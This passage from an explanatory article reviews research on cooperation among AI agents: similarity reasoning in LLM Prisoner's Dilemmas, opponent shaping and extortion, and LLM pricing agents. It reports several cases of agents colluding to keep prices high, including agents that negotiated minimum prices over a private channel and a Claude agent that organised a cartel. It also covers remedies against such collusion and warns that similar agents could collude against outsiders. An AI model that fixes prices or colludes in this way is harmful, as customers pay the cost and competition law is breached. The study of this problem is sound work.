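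An agent with access to the oracle can consider every program that might use it. The agent and its partners are all such programs, so the programs each agent considers include the ones actually running. Meulemans and colleagues extend earlier work on this idea to agents that predict themselves. They also propose an alternative oracle, which requires all agents to start with the same beliefs and to plan only a limited number of steps ahead. No real computer can fully implement either oracle. The construction therefore proves that unlimited mutual prediction is consistent, but it does not show how to build agents that achieve it.

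### Do language models cooperate with similar agents?

In a follow-up study, *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested the theory on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI agents. They found that optimally planning agents consistently reached stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. The researchers attribute this to similarity inference, in which an agent works out whether its partner behaves as it does and then treats its own decision as evidence of what its partner will do.

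The result suggests that better planning need not lead to defection. But such games have few actions and known payoffs, so an agent can easily see whether its partner behaves as it does. Agents in a real market have different instructions and see only part of what the others do. Fear of retaliation can also lead partners who meet repeatedly to cooperate, so it is hard to tell from cooperation alone whether similarity is the cause.

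Without help of this kind, recent models rarely cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde reports an average score of 0.072 for six models, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means full cooperation.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether models cooperate more when told how similar their partner is. The models played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told each agent in the prompt to maximise its own points and gave it a score from 0% to 100% for how alike the two agents were in reasoning and reaching conclusions. Each model answered ten times at each score. In the follow-up study, agents had to infer similarity from past interactions instead.

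| Model | Response to a higher similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from no cooperation at 0% to full cooperation, reached at scores between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rose to 70% cooperation at a score of 80%, then fell to none |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never cooperated |
| GPT-4o | Chose largely at random, cooperating slightly more at higher scores |

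Some models treated similarity as a reason to defect. At a similarity score of 100%, both GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku reasoned that an identical partner would also see that defecting is the better choice whatever the other does, so both players would defect. Models that cooperated more often treated the score as the chance that the partner would copy their choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth twice the score and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better above a threshold of 50%. A few answers assumed that a partner that didn't match would do the opposite, which raises the threshold to 75%. A score of 60% can therefore justify either choice, depending on the assumption.

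Kundu and colleagues turned the copying interpretation into an equilibrium concept. A strategy that everyone follows is a similarity equilibrium if no agent would gain by switching to another, assuming that each of the others would make the same switch with probability *b*. When *b* is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, the strategy must be the one that works best for the agents when they all follow it. In the two-rule example, the old rule is stable until *b* exceeds 3/4. This threshold is higher than the 2/3 calculated earlier because an agent that keeps the old rule can now count on its partner to keep it too.

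This concept requires evidential reasoning, but an earlier theory of similarity-based cooperation does not. Kundu and colleagues describe a 2023 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues in which each player submits a policy that chooses an action after seeing how different the two policies are. If both policies cooperate only when the difference is small, a player that switches to a defecting policy increases the difference and causes the other policy to defect. Even a causal reasoner then has a reason to cooperate, but only if the measure of difference is reliable.

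### Can agents trust a similarity score?

The models' behaviour partly followed the theory. When Kundu and colleagues made a partner's cooperation more valuable, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once scores reached just 10% to 30%. Gemini also switched more sharply at 50% when it reasoned for longer.

But the models also responded to meaningless similarity scores. When Kundu and colleagues told them that some scores came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as these scores rose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored them, though at a random score of 100% DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned a score but gave no number. When the prompt described how different the agents were instead of how similar, Gemma cooperated only at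 a difference of 0%.

The researchers then used scores from real comparisons of five models. In the table, an average payoff of 1 means everyone defected, and 2 means everyone cooperated.

| Test used for the comparison | Score from agreement between answers | Score from a model judging the other's answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
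| Problems that divide causal and evidential theory | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert-level exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

On the exam questions, the models' answers often differed, but when the models read each other's reasoning, they judged themselves much more alike than their answers suggested. They cooperated because of this overestimate, so an agent that reasoned in a familiar style but always defected could exploit them.

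The evidence is weaker for larger groups and for agents in different positions. In a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, the theoretical threshold is still 50%, but only Gemini cooperated at high rates at scores of 60% and above. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time. All five games in the study were also symmetric. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent may run on the same model, but they don't choose between the same actions, so neither can simply ask what would happen if both did the same. Both Tewolde and Kundu and colleagues also warn that similar agents could collude against outsiders.

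### When copies need to do different things

In 1994 the economist Brian Arthur described a problem based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide separately whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if no more than 60 turn up. Any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, because they all go if they expect a quiet night and all stay home if they expect a crowd. In Arthur's simulations, people used a variety of forecasting rules, and attendance fluctuated around 60.

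Suppose a quiet evening at the bar is worth 1, a crowded one is worth −1, and staying at home is worth 0. The table shows how 100 copies would do under different methods.

| How the agents choose | Average attendance | Average payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|
| All go | 100 | −1 |
| All stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Each goes with a 60% chance | 60 | about 0 |
| Each goes with a 50% chance | 50 | 0.48 |
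| Sixty have a place each week, in rotation | 60 | 0.60 |

If copies that reason evidentially can only choose between going to the bar and staying home, they all stay home. They do much better if they can choose a probability of going. When each agent treats the others' probabilities as fixed, the symmetric equilibrium is about 60%, where going is worth no more on average than staying home. An agent that expects its copies to use the same probability as it does will prefer about 50%, which makes overcrowding rare. Assigning places is better still, because the bar can then be filled without risking overcrowding.

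The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced the problem to the minority game in 1997. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. If 101 copies all make the same choice, nobody wins. If each copy tosses its own coin, 46 or 47 win on average. Assigning 50 copies to one side and 51 to the other would let 50 win.

Identical programs that receive identical input and use no randomness will always act alike, however well they reason. To act differently, they need separate random draws or distinguishing input, such as a number assigned to each. Two copies that must take different tasks can each toss a coin until the results differ, which takes two attempts on average. If they have numbers, they can follow the rule that agent 1 takes the first task. This works like the property rule in the first section, where arrival order determined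 who used the land.

Language models behave somewhat randomly, but often not enough to make copies choose differently. In an experiment Anthropic describes, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch of the shared code "mvp-game-loop". In another test, each agent in a swarm had to create something impressive. More than half built one of the same two kinds of program, although they could have talked and divided up the work. Judging by the two-thirds game, raising the temperature may not make copies different enough.

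Anthropic also had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, with no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that asked for access 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Similarity is only part of the explanation, since unrelated agents competing for the same capacity would also have had reason to ask more often. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with mixed models, so it is unclear how much the agents' similarity worsened the congestion.

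Similarity did not guarantee cooperation either. In Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents could communicate and all settled on the same strategy, but then all defected at the same time. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, though it notes that success would depend on the agents' instructions and motivations and on how readily the model collaborates. It also expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models.

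### How much is a copy's agreement worth?

Copies that act alike also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 11 agents each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. The majority is right 92% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time, no better than a single agent, if they always give the same answer.

Most cases lie between these extremes. When *n* equally accurate agents estimate a quantity and the correlation between any two agents' errors is *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of

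*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and even a million are worth no more than two. Adding more copies soon stops helping, so it is better to add an agent with different evidence or a different model whose errors are less closely related.

An agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy benefits from being able to infer the copy's choice from its own. When the agent wants a second opinion, however, the copy's agreement adds almost nothing, because the agent could have predicted it. Disagreement is more informative, because if two copies with the same evidence reach different answers, chance affected at least one of them and neither answer deserves much confidence.

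## Do agents that anticipate retaliation cooperate, extort or fix prices?

Two agents that aren't copies of each other can still cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they expect to meet again. Each can make its later choices depend on what the other does now, and the prospect of retaliation may keep both cooperating. A cartel works the same way. Its sellers cooperate by all keeping their prices high, at their customers' expense.

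### How repetition adds equilibria

Suppose two agents play indefinitely instead of once, with the payoffs from the previous section. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A payoff in the next round is worth *δ* times as much to them as the same payoff now. The discount factor *δ* is close to 1 for a patient agent. Both agents cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever, a strategy called grim trigger.

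An agent that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. An agent that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if *δ* is 1/2 or more, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium for patient agents.

Under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can also sustain, as an equilibrium, almost any other pattern that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force that player to accept. They could take turns defecting, for an average of about 2.5 each, and permanent defection also remains an equilibrium. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, stress that this theory identifies which outcomes can last but doesn't predict which one a group of learning agents will reach.

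For a cartel, suppose *n* firms sell the same product at the same cost, and customers buy from the cheapest. If all of them charge the monopoly price, they share the monopoly profit Π equally. A firm that charges slightly less takes nearly all of Π for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, and nobody makes a profit again. Staying in the cartel is worthwhile if

Π/[*n*(1 − *δ*)] ≥ Π, or *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

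Collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 with two firms, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. It gets harder as firms join because each firm's share of the profit shrinks, while the profit from cheating stays the same.

Faster repricing makes collusion easier. A firm that undercuts the collusive price profits only until its rivals respond with a price war, so it gains less if they respond sooner. If firms discount the future at an annual rate *r* and rivals respond after *T* years, the discount factor is *e*^(−*rT*). The table uses a rate of 5%.

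| Time before rivals respond | Discount factor | Largest number of firms that can collude |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 0.951 | 20 |
| A month | 0.9958 | 240 |
| A day | 0.99986 | 7,300 |

A cartel of 7,300 firms is unrealistic, but the figure shows that impatience hardly limits collusion between programs that reprice daily. Other obstacles matter more. The firms have to settle on a price without discussing it, notice when someone undercuts it, and keep new competitors out. Daily repricing also does little to sustain collusion if customers place a few very large orders, because a firm could undercut the others and win one before they responded.

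*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas with pricing agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The agents did not know how demand worked. Two agents prompted to care about long-run profit charged about 22% more than the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium price of a single round). Two agents that cared only about the present charged roughly the competitive price. The increase was 10% when only one of the two was patient, and 7% when one had less access to market data than the other.

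| Patient agents | Discount factor needed in the simple model | Increase over the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3% |

The increase with three agents doesn't fit the simple model. It may occur because competitive prices usually fall as sellers are added, so the same high price is a larger percentage above them. Three agents took longer than two to settle, and five never sustained high prices during the experiment.

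### Shaping a partner that learns

Grim trigger works on a partner that foresees the punishment. A partner that learns by trial and error has to experience the consequences first, so an agent can influence what that partner learns. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method for doing this, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA).

The two-rule example shows how it works. Let *x* and *y* be the probabilities that A and B follow the new rule. Their average payoffs are

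*V*_A = 5*xy* − 3*x* − *y* + 3

*V*_B = 5*xy* − 3*y* − *x* + 3

An ordinary learner follows its gradient, the rate at which its payoff rises as it changes its own behaviour. A's gradient is 5*y* − 3. At an even split this is −0.5, so A moves towards the old rule, and so does B. A LOLA learner assumes that B is about to take a learning step of size *η*, and follows

∂*V*_A/∂*x* + *η* (∂*V*_A/∂*y*)(∂²*V*_B/∂*x*∂*y*)

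The first bracket in the extra term is what A gains when B moves towards the new rule, here 5*x* − 1. The second is how much a change in A's behaviour alters B's next learning step, here 5. If *η* is 0.2, the extra term is 1.5 at an even split, and A's gradient changes from −0.5 to 1. A therefore moves towards the new rule even though this lowers its current payoff. If both then learn in small steps, B moves towards the old rule until A's probability of choosing the new one passes 60%. B then reverses direction, and both end on the new rule. Two ordinary learners starting from the same point end on the old rule.

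LOLA is inconsistent when both agents use it, because each treats the other as an ordinary learner. At an even split, each predicts that the other's gradient is −0.5 when it is really 1, so each gets even the direction of the other's move wrong. The mistake is harmless here, but an agent could equally make a sacrifice based on a wrong forecast. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adds that LOLA requires an agent to know its partner's learning rule, relies on noisy calculations and considers only the immediate effect on the partner's learning. Even so, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

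A later method, Advantage Alignment, avoids most of these calculations. An action's advantage is how much better it is for an agent than what the agent would get on average in that situation. Ordinary learners reinforce actions with a high advantage for themselves, *A*ᵢ. With one partner *j*, the new method reinforces

*A*ᵢ + *βγH*ᵢ*A*ⱼ

where *H*ᵢ adds up the agent's own past advantages, giving recent ones more weight, *γ* is its discount factor and *β* sets the strength of the effect. If things have gone better than expected for the agent, it favours actions that help its partner. If they have gone worse, it favours actions that hurt its partner.

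In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) tested opponent shaping in a simulated economy where five companies and three investors face a century of climate risk. Agents trained this way ended with more total wealth than agents trained by standard methods. The researchers first had to make spending on climate protection 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, because otherwise the agents' private interests didn't really conflict with the common interest.

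### Extortion

Shaping can also produce a very unequal result. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can fix the ratio in which the two players share the gains from cooperation. With the payoffs used above, one such player cooperates with these probabilities:

- 11/13 if both cooperated in the last round;
- 1/2 if it alone cooperated;
- 7/26 if it alone defected;
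- 0 if both defected.

Whatever the partner does, the extortioner's average gain over what mutual defection would earn is then three times the partner's. The partner does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.91 a round while the extortioner earns 3.73. A partner that adjusts its behaviour to earn more therefore tends towards cooperating, despite the unequal split.

A partner that refuses to adjust can't be extorted. If it always defects, both players get 1. Two extortioners that never change their strategies also get 1 each, because each one's gain above 1 can be three times the other's only if both gains are zero.

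### From extortion to cooperation

The result can be different if extortioners keep learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on the Prisoner's Dilemma in games of 100 rounds. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple players with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating (one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round). Nobody told the learners which kind of partner they faced. The learners ended up cooperating with each other under both training methods the researchers tried.

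Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in separate steps:

- An agent trained only against the random players learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and switch to a best reply. It did this without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning.
- The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because the frozen agent adapted to whatever treatment it got.
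- They then trained two extortioners against each other. Each put pressure on the other to cooperate, and both became more cooperative, first within games and then across training.

Two ablations, each removing one part of the set-up, support this explanation. In one, the researchers told agents at the start of each game who their partner was, so the agents no longer had to infer this from the partner's moves. In the other, agents trained only against another learner. Agents ended in mutual defection in both cases. Agents that adapt to their partner are open to extortion, but if they didn't adapt, neither could teach the other to cooperate.

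Weis and colleagues suggest that cooperation could emerge in the same way among large language models, which also learn in context and train on varied material. The evidence for this is indirect, because the networks were small and played a single game. In Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, however, Claude agents all defected at once. The theory allows for both cooperation and defection, because Weis and colleagues relate the end point of one of their training methods to the embedded equilibria of the previous section, which include mutual defection.

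### When only one side shapes

Garcia Segura and colleagues gave two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, unequal roles. The naive learner updated its parameters after every 20-round episode to increase its own payoff. The shaper updated only after five episodes, so its training rewarded it for the effect it had on the naive learner's updates. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes.

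| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper's opponent did far worse than it would have under mutual defection. Extortion of the kind Press and Dyson described can't push an opponent this low, because the victim always gains something by giving in. This opponent could have secured a payoff of at least 1 a round by always defecting, so the shaper was exploiting a flaw in how it learned. During training, the shaper cut its own cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly stopped cooperating altogether. Giving a naive learner extra information about past rounds did not produce the same effect.

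Shaping can help both sides when their interests agree, as in the stag hunt. Pairs of naive learners settled on the worse equilibrium in 90% of runs, while a shaper always led its partner to the better one. When the shaper received an extra reward for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the naive learner's average payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86.

The two studies differ mainly in whether both agents could influence each other's learning. In the experiments of Weis and colleagues, both could, and neither could keep an advantage. In those of Garcia Segura and colleagues, only one agent planned across its partner's learning updates. This suggests that a company takes a risk if it repeatedly retrains an agent on its dealings with a rival whose agent plans further ahead. The experiment used one small model and games with two options, so we can't infer from it how large the risk is for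 current models.

### Pricing algorithms before language models

These mechanisms work the same way whether cooperation helps or harms outsiders. Economists had already found signs of harmful cooperation in simpler pricing programs. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which programs set prices using Q-learning, a method of estimating the long-run value of each action by trial and error. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices.

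The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in pricing patterns. Because stations that do well might also be more likely to adopt, the researchers used adoption decisions made at the brands' headquarters to account for this. In an earlier working paper, Assad reported that margins rose by 9% on average at stations with local competitors but did not rise at stations without them. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did.

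This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helps each station predict demand, because a single adopter should then benefit too. It fits the idea that the programs responded to each other, but the data can't show whether they learned to do so or were designed to. Harrington (2024) discusses a different possibility, that competitors buy their pricing rule from the same outside developer.

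### Language models that set prices

Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, so some economists doubted that companies would use it. Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

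Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts tested. They rose further under the prompt that warned against undermining profitability than under the one that mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. With the profitability warning, profits came close to monopoly levels. When Fish and colleagues repeated that version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

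The agents' notes suggested that they were trying to avoid a price war. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose its price again. It then charged 0.039 more on average. The effect is real but small compared with the 0.92 gap between cost and the monopoly price.

Other results fit the theory of repeated games less well. In theory, less patient firms should find it harder to collude, but prices barely changed (1.685 instead of 1.689) when the prompt told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. Keppo and colleagues did find lower prices among impatient agents, but their instructions specified how far ahead the agents should look. A general instruction to prefer earlier profits may not have made the agents less patient.

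In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs each aimed to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that a Claude agent told to maximise profit also organised a cartel in a simulated vending-machine business.

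Without the private channel, Anthropic's agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone doesn't establish it, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price under fierce competition. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far prices were above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report.

Whether language models keep prices high also depends on how a company uses them. Bichler and colleagues studied markets where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that set a new price every period after reading both sides' full price history kept prices high when they played each other. Other agents chose a set of probabilities for different prices every 25 periods, based on a summary of their results, and their prices fell towards the competitive level. When the researchers paired agents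 with different set-ups, one agent sometimes held its price high while the other sold just below it. The first occasionally cut its price to win some customers back.

### Mixed markets

Real competitors may use models from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in each market and used inexpensive models from four developers, with reasoning off or at its minimum. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72% and DeepSeek Flash 24%. GPT-5 nano captured none because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

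Mixing models did not reduce collusion on average. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, and those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

Gemini opened with the highest prices and kept them highest, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in the same market because they charged a few cents less. Economists see the same pattern in human markets, where a price leader loses sales to the firms that follow it. Similarly, when Fish and colleagues paired agents using their two different prompts, the agent with the lower price earned more.

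Keppo and colleagues found that some differences between agents limit price increases more than others. A patient language model paired with a Q-learning program raised prices by only 2% to 8%. When a 32-billion-parameter model was paired with a 14-billion-parameter one, prices were still 21% above the competitive level, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. Competition authorities therefore can't assume that a variety of models will protect customers.

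### Threats or failed learning?

High prices can arise without any fear of retaliation. Suppose two identical programs with no costs share 100 customers and always try the same prices at the same time. Each earns 500 when both charge 10 and 400 when both charge 8, so each learns to charge 10. Because their prices never differ, neither learns that charging 8 while the other charges 10 would earn it 800. A program that explored more would soon start undercutting.

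Several economists, whose findings Lee summarises, have argued that some apparent collusion is of this kind. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin traced seemingly collusive prices to too little exploration, as did Arnoud den Boer and colleagues in separate work. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza traced them to the structure of the learning rule. John Asker and colleagues found that prices depend on whether a program also estimates what it would have earned from prices it did not charge. In the example, a program that made such estimates would learn about the 800.

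Bichler and colleagues had seven standard learning programs compete in pairs for ten million periods. Of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. Two copies of UCB, which always picks the price with the highest optimistic estimate, stayed near the maximum. They may have moved in step like the programs in the example.

If both sellers in this market drive their regret (defined in the second section) to zero, each can earn no more than the smallest possible price step on each sale. High prices can last if the sellers only do as well as the best single price would have done. Sellers that learn more thoroughly are therefore more competitive here, unless they also learn to anticipate each other's reactions.

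One way to tell threats from failed learning is to force one agent to cut its price and watch how the others respond. Calvano and colleagues found that their programs punished the cut and then returned to high prices, which supports the threat explanation. The evidence for language models is mixed. Under the more collusive prompt of Fish and colleagues, an agent whose rival had just cut its price by 0.10 cut its own by only about 0.01 in the next period. In Lee's settled markets, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only about one time in five.

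Responses this weak would hardly deter a rival that knew about them, though the agents may react more sharply to large price cuts than the averages show. The agents may keep prices high because they wrongly expect undercutting to start a price war, and they may never undercut to test this.

### Competition law and the idea of agreement

Customers pay the same whatever the reason for high prices, but competition law generally treats high prices as collusion only if there was an agreement. The minimum prices that Anthropic's agents negotiated look like an agreement, although a court would have to decide whether the agents' owners were responsible. Agents that only watch each other's prices make no agreement in the usual sense, and agents that have failed to learn don't even respond to each other.

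The owners may also have acted in good faith. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, and it answered that it would not. Several merchants could each get this assurance, use the same model and end up charging collusive prices.

American authorities have so far concentrated on what people do to make coordination easier. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted information sharing between competitors. Keppo and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this approach, since prices rose much less when one agent had less data. Senators introduced a bill against algorithmic price-fixing in 2024. Keppo and colleagues quote a senior Justice Department official's warning about "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement", and suggest that merger reviews should consider whether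 a merger would give competing programs the same objectives.

Rules that target conduct may single out the wrong firm. In Lee's mixed markets, the seller that led prices upwards was not the one that gained most from the higher prices. According to Bichler and colleagues, inspecting a model and its prompt isn't enough to tell whether it will collude, because the same model can collude or compete depending on the information it receives and how often it sets prices.

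In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three remedies for collusion in the market that Fish and colleagues used. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, which colluded less than GPT-4 to begin with. Under the more collusive prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% above the monopoly price.

- A warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not remove the problem.
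- Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level. The damages grew with the overcharge, so a higher price cost the agents more. In the theory behind this remedy, a fixed fine has no effect on the price that an established cartel charges.
- Adding a competitor that set prices at random had the largest effect, and pushed prices below the competitive level for that market.

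*Institutional AI* (2026) studied markets in which firms choose how much to produce. Lee reports that an outside enforcement system reduced collusion in these markets, but a ban written into the prompt did not. Both studies suggest that changing what agents gain from high prices works better than telling them not to collude. But a regulator charging damages in a real market would have to estimate the competitive price, which Garra could calculate exactly.

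## Can readable code, contracts or mediators make good outcomes stable?

The most effective remedies for price-fixing in the previous section changed what agents gain from each choice. Designers can use the same approach to make good outcomes stable, by letting agents read one another's code, sign binding contracts or hand their decisions to a third party. Each of these can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium even in a Prisoner's Dilemma that agents play only once.

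### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other programs' code and then picks an action. The programs are in a program equilibrium if no player could gain by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example, from the first section, is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that programs of this type can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

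These equilibria are fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two such programs defect if one contains an extra comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example where the programs would probably have to differ. Two charitable funds each have $10,000. Each values a dollar spent on global warming at 2 and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both spend on global warming, each gets a value of 40,000, and if both clean their streets, each gets 30,000. If only one cleans its streets, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000. The funds therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma. The AI system managing each fund might need code specific to that fund's causes, so a test for identical code would fail even if both systems were willing to cooperate.

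### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced the test for identical code with a test of behaviour. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

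Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. The programs cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a proof system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" for some statement *P*, then it can also prove *P* itself.

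Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *P* is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and *P* will be true. The proof system can prove this implication from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove *P* itself, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The theorem's proof uses a sentence *S* that means "if *S* is provable, then *P*". Suppose *S* is provable. The system can then prove both *S* and that *S* is provable, which together give *P*. So *P* is provable, and therefore true. This shows that if *S* is provable, then *P* is true, which is what *S* means. The system has therefore proved *S*, and *P* follows.

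FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different proof systems. But FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, although it would earn more by defecting against them. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that cooperate with everyone.

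Critch proved that programs can cooperate in this way even when they can search only for proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. The method is harder to apply to language models, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do.

### Cooperation by simulation

An agent can run another program without understanding it. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld described a program that avoids the endless loop discussed in the first section. It usually runs its opponent and copies the result, but with a small probability it cooperates without running the opponent.

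Suppose the probability is 0.05 and two copies of the program meet. The first has a 5% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs the second, which has a 5% chance of cooperating at once and otherwise runs the first again, and so on. The chance of reaching each further level is 0.95 times the chance of reaching the one before, so the average number of levels is

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/0.05 = 20

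About 0.6% of these chains go deeper than 100 levels. Each chain ends with a program that cooperates, and every program above it copies that choice, so both players cooperate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each gets 3. An opponent that always defects gets 5 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2.

The method also works in the two-rule example. Suppose a program follows the new rule 5% of the time and otherwise copies its partner. A partner that always follows the new rule gets 4, while one that always follows the old rule gets about 2.95.

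With three players, each program would have to run two others, starting 1.9 new simulations on average. The number of simulations would tend to grow, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers. Each program uses the stream to determine how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place. It simulates everyone's choices in those rounds and responds as it would in a real repeated game. Each earlier round has fewer rounds before it to simulate, so the process ends.

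With shared random numbers, simulation-based programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit that player to. Without them, no such program can sustain all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates who get ten gold pieces each if they all cooperate. If one pirate runs off with the gold, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets nine. Suppose one pirate's program makes that pirate run off at random three-quarters of the time. The other two pirates' programs simulate it separately, so sometimes only one simulation shows the theft and only one pirate hires a lawyer. The thief averages more than ten, so cooperation breaks down.

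Simulating a language-model agent would require its model, its instructions and access to the same tools. Companies are unlikely to give all of this to a competitor. Even with two players, each decision would also take about 20 runs on average.

### Too many equilibria and hasty commitments

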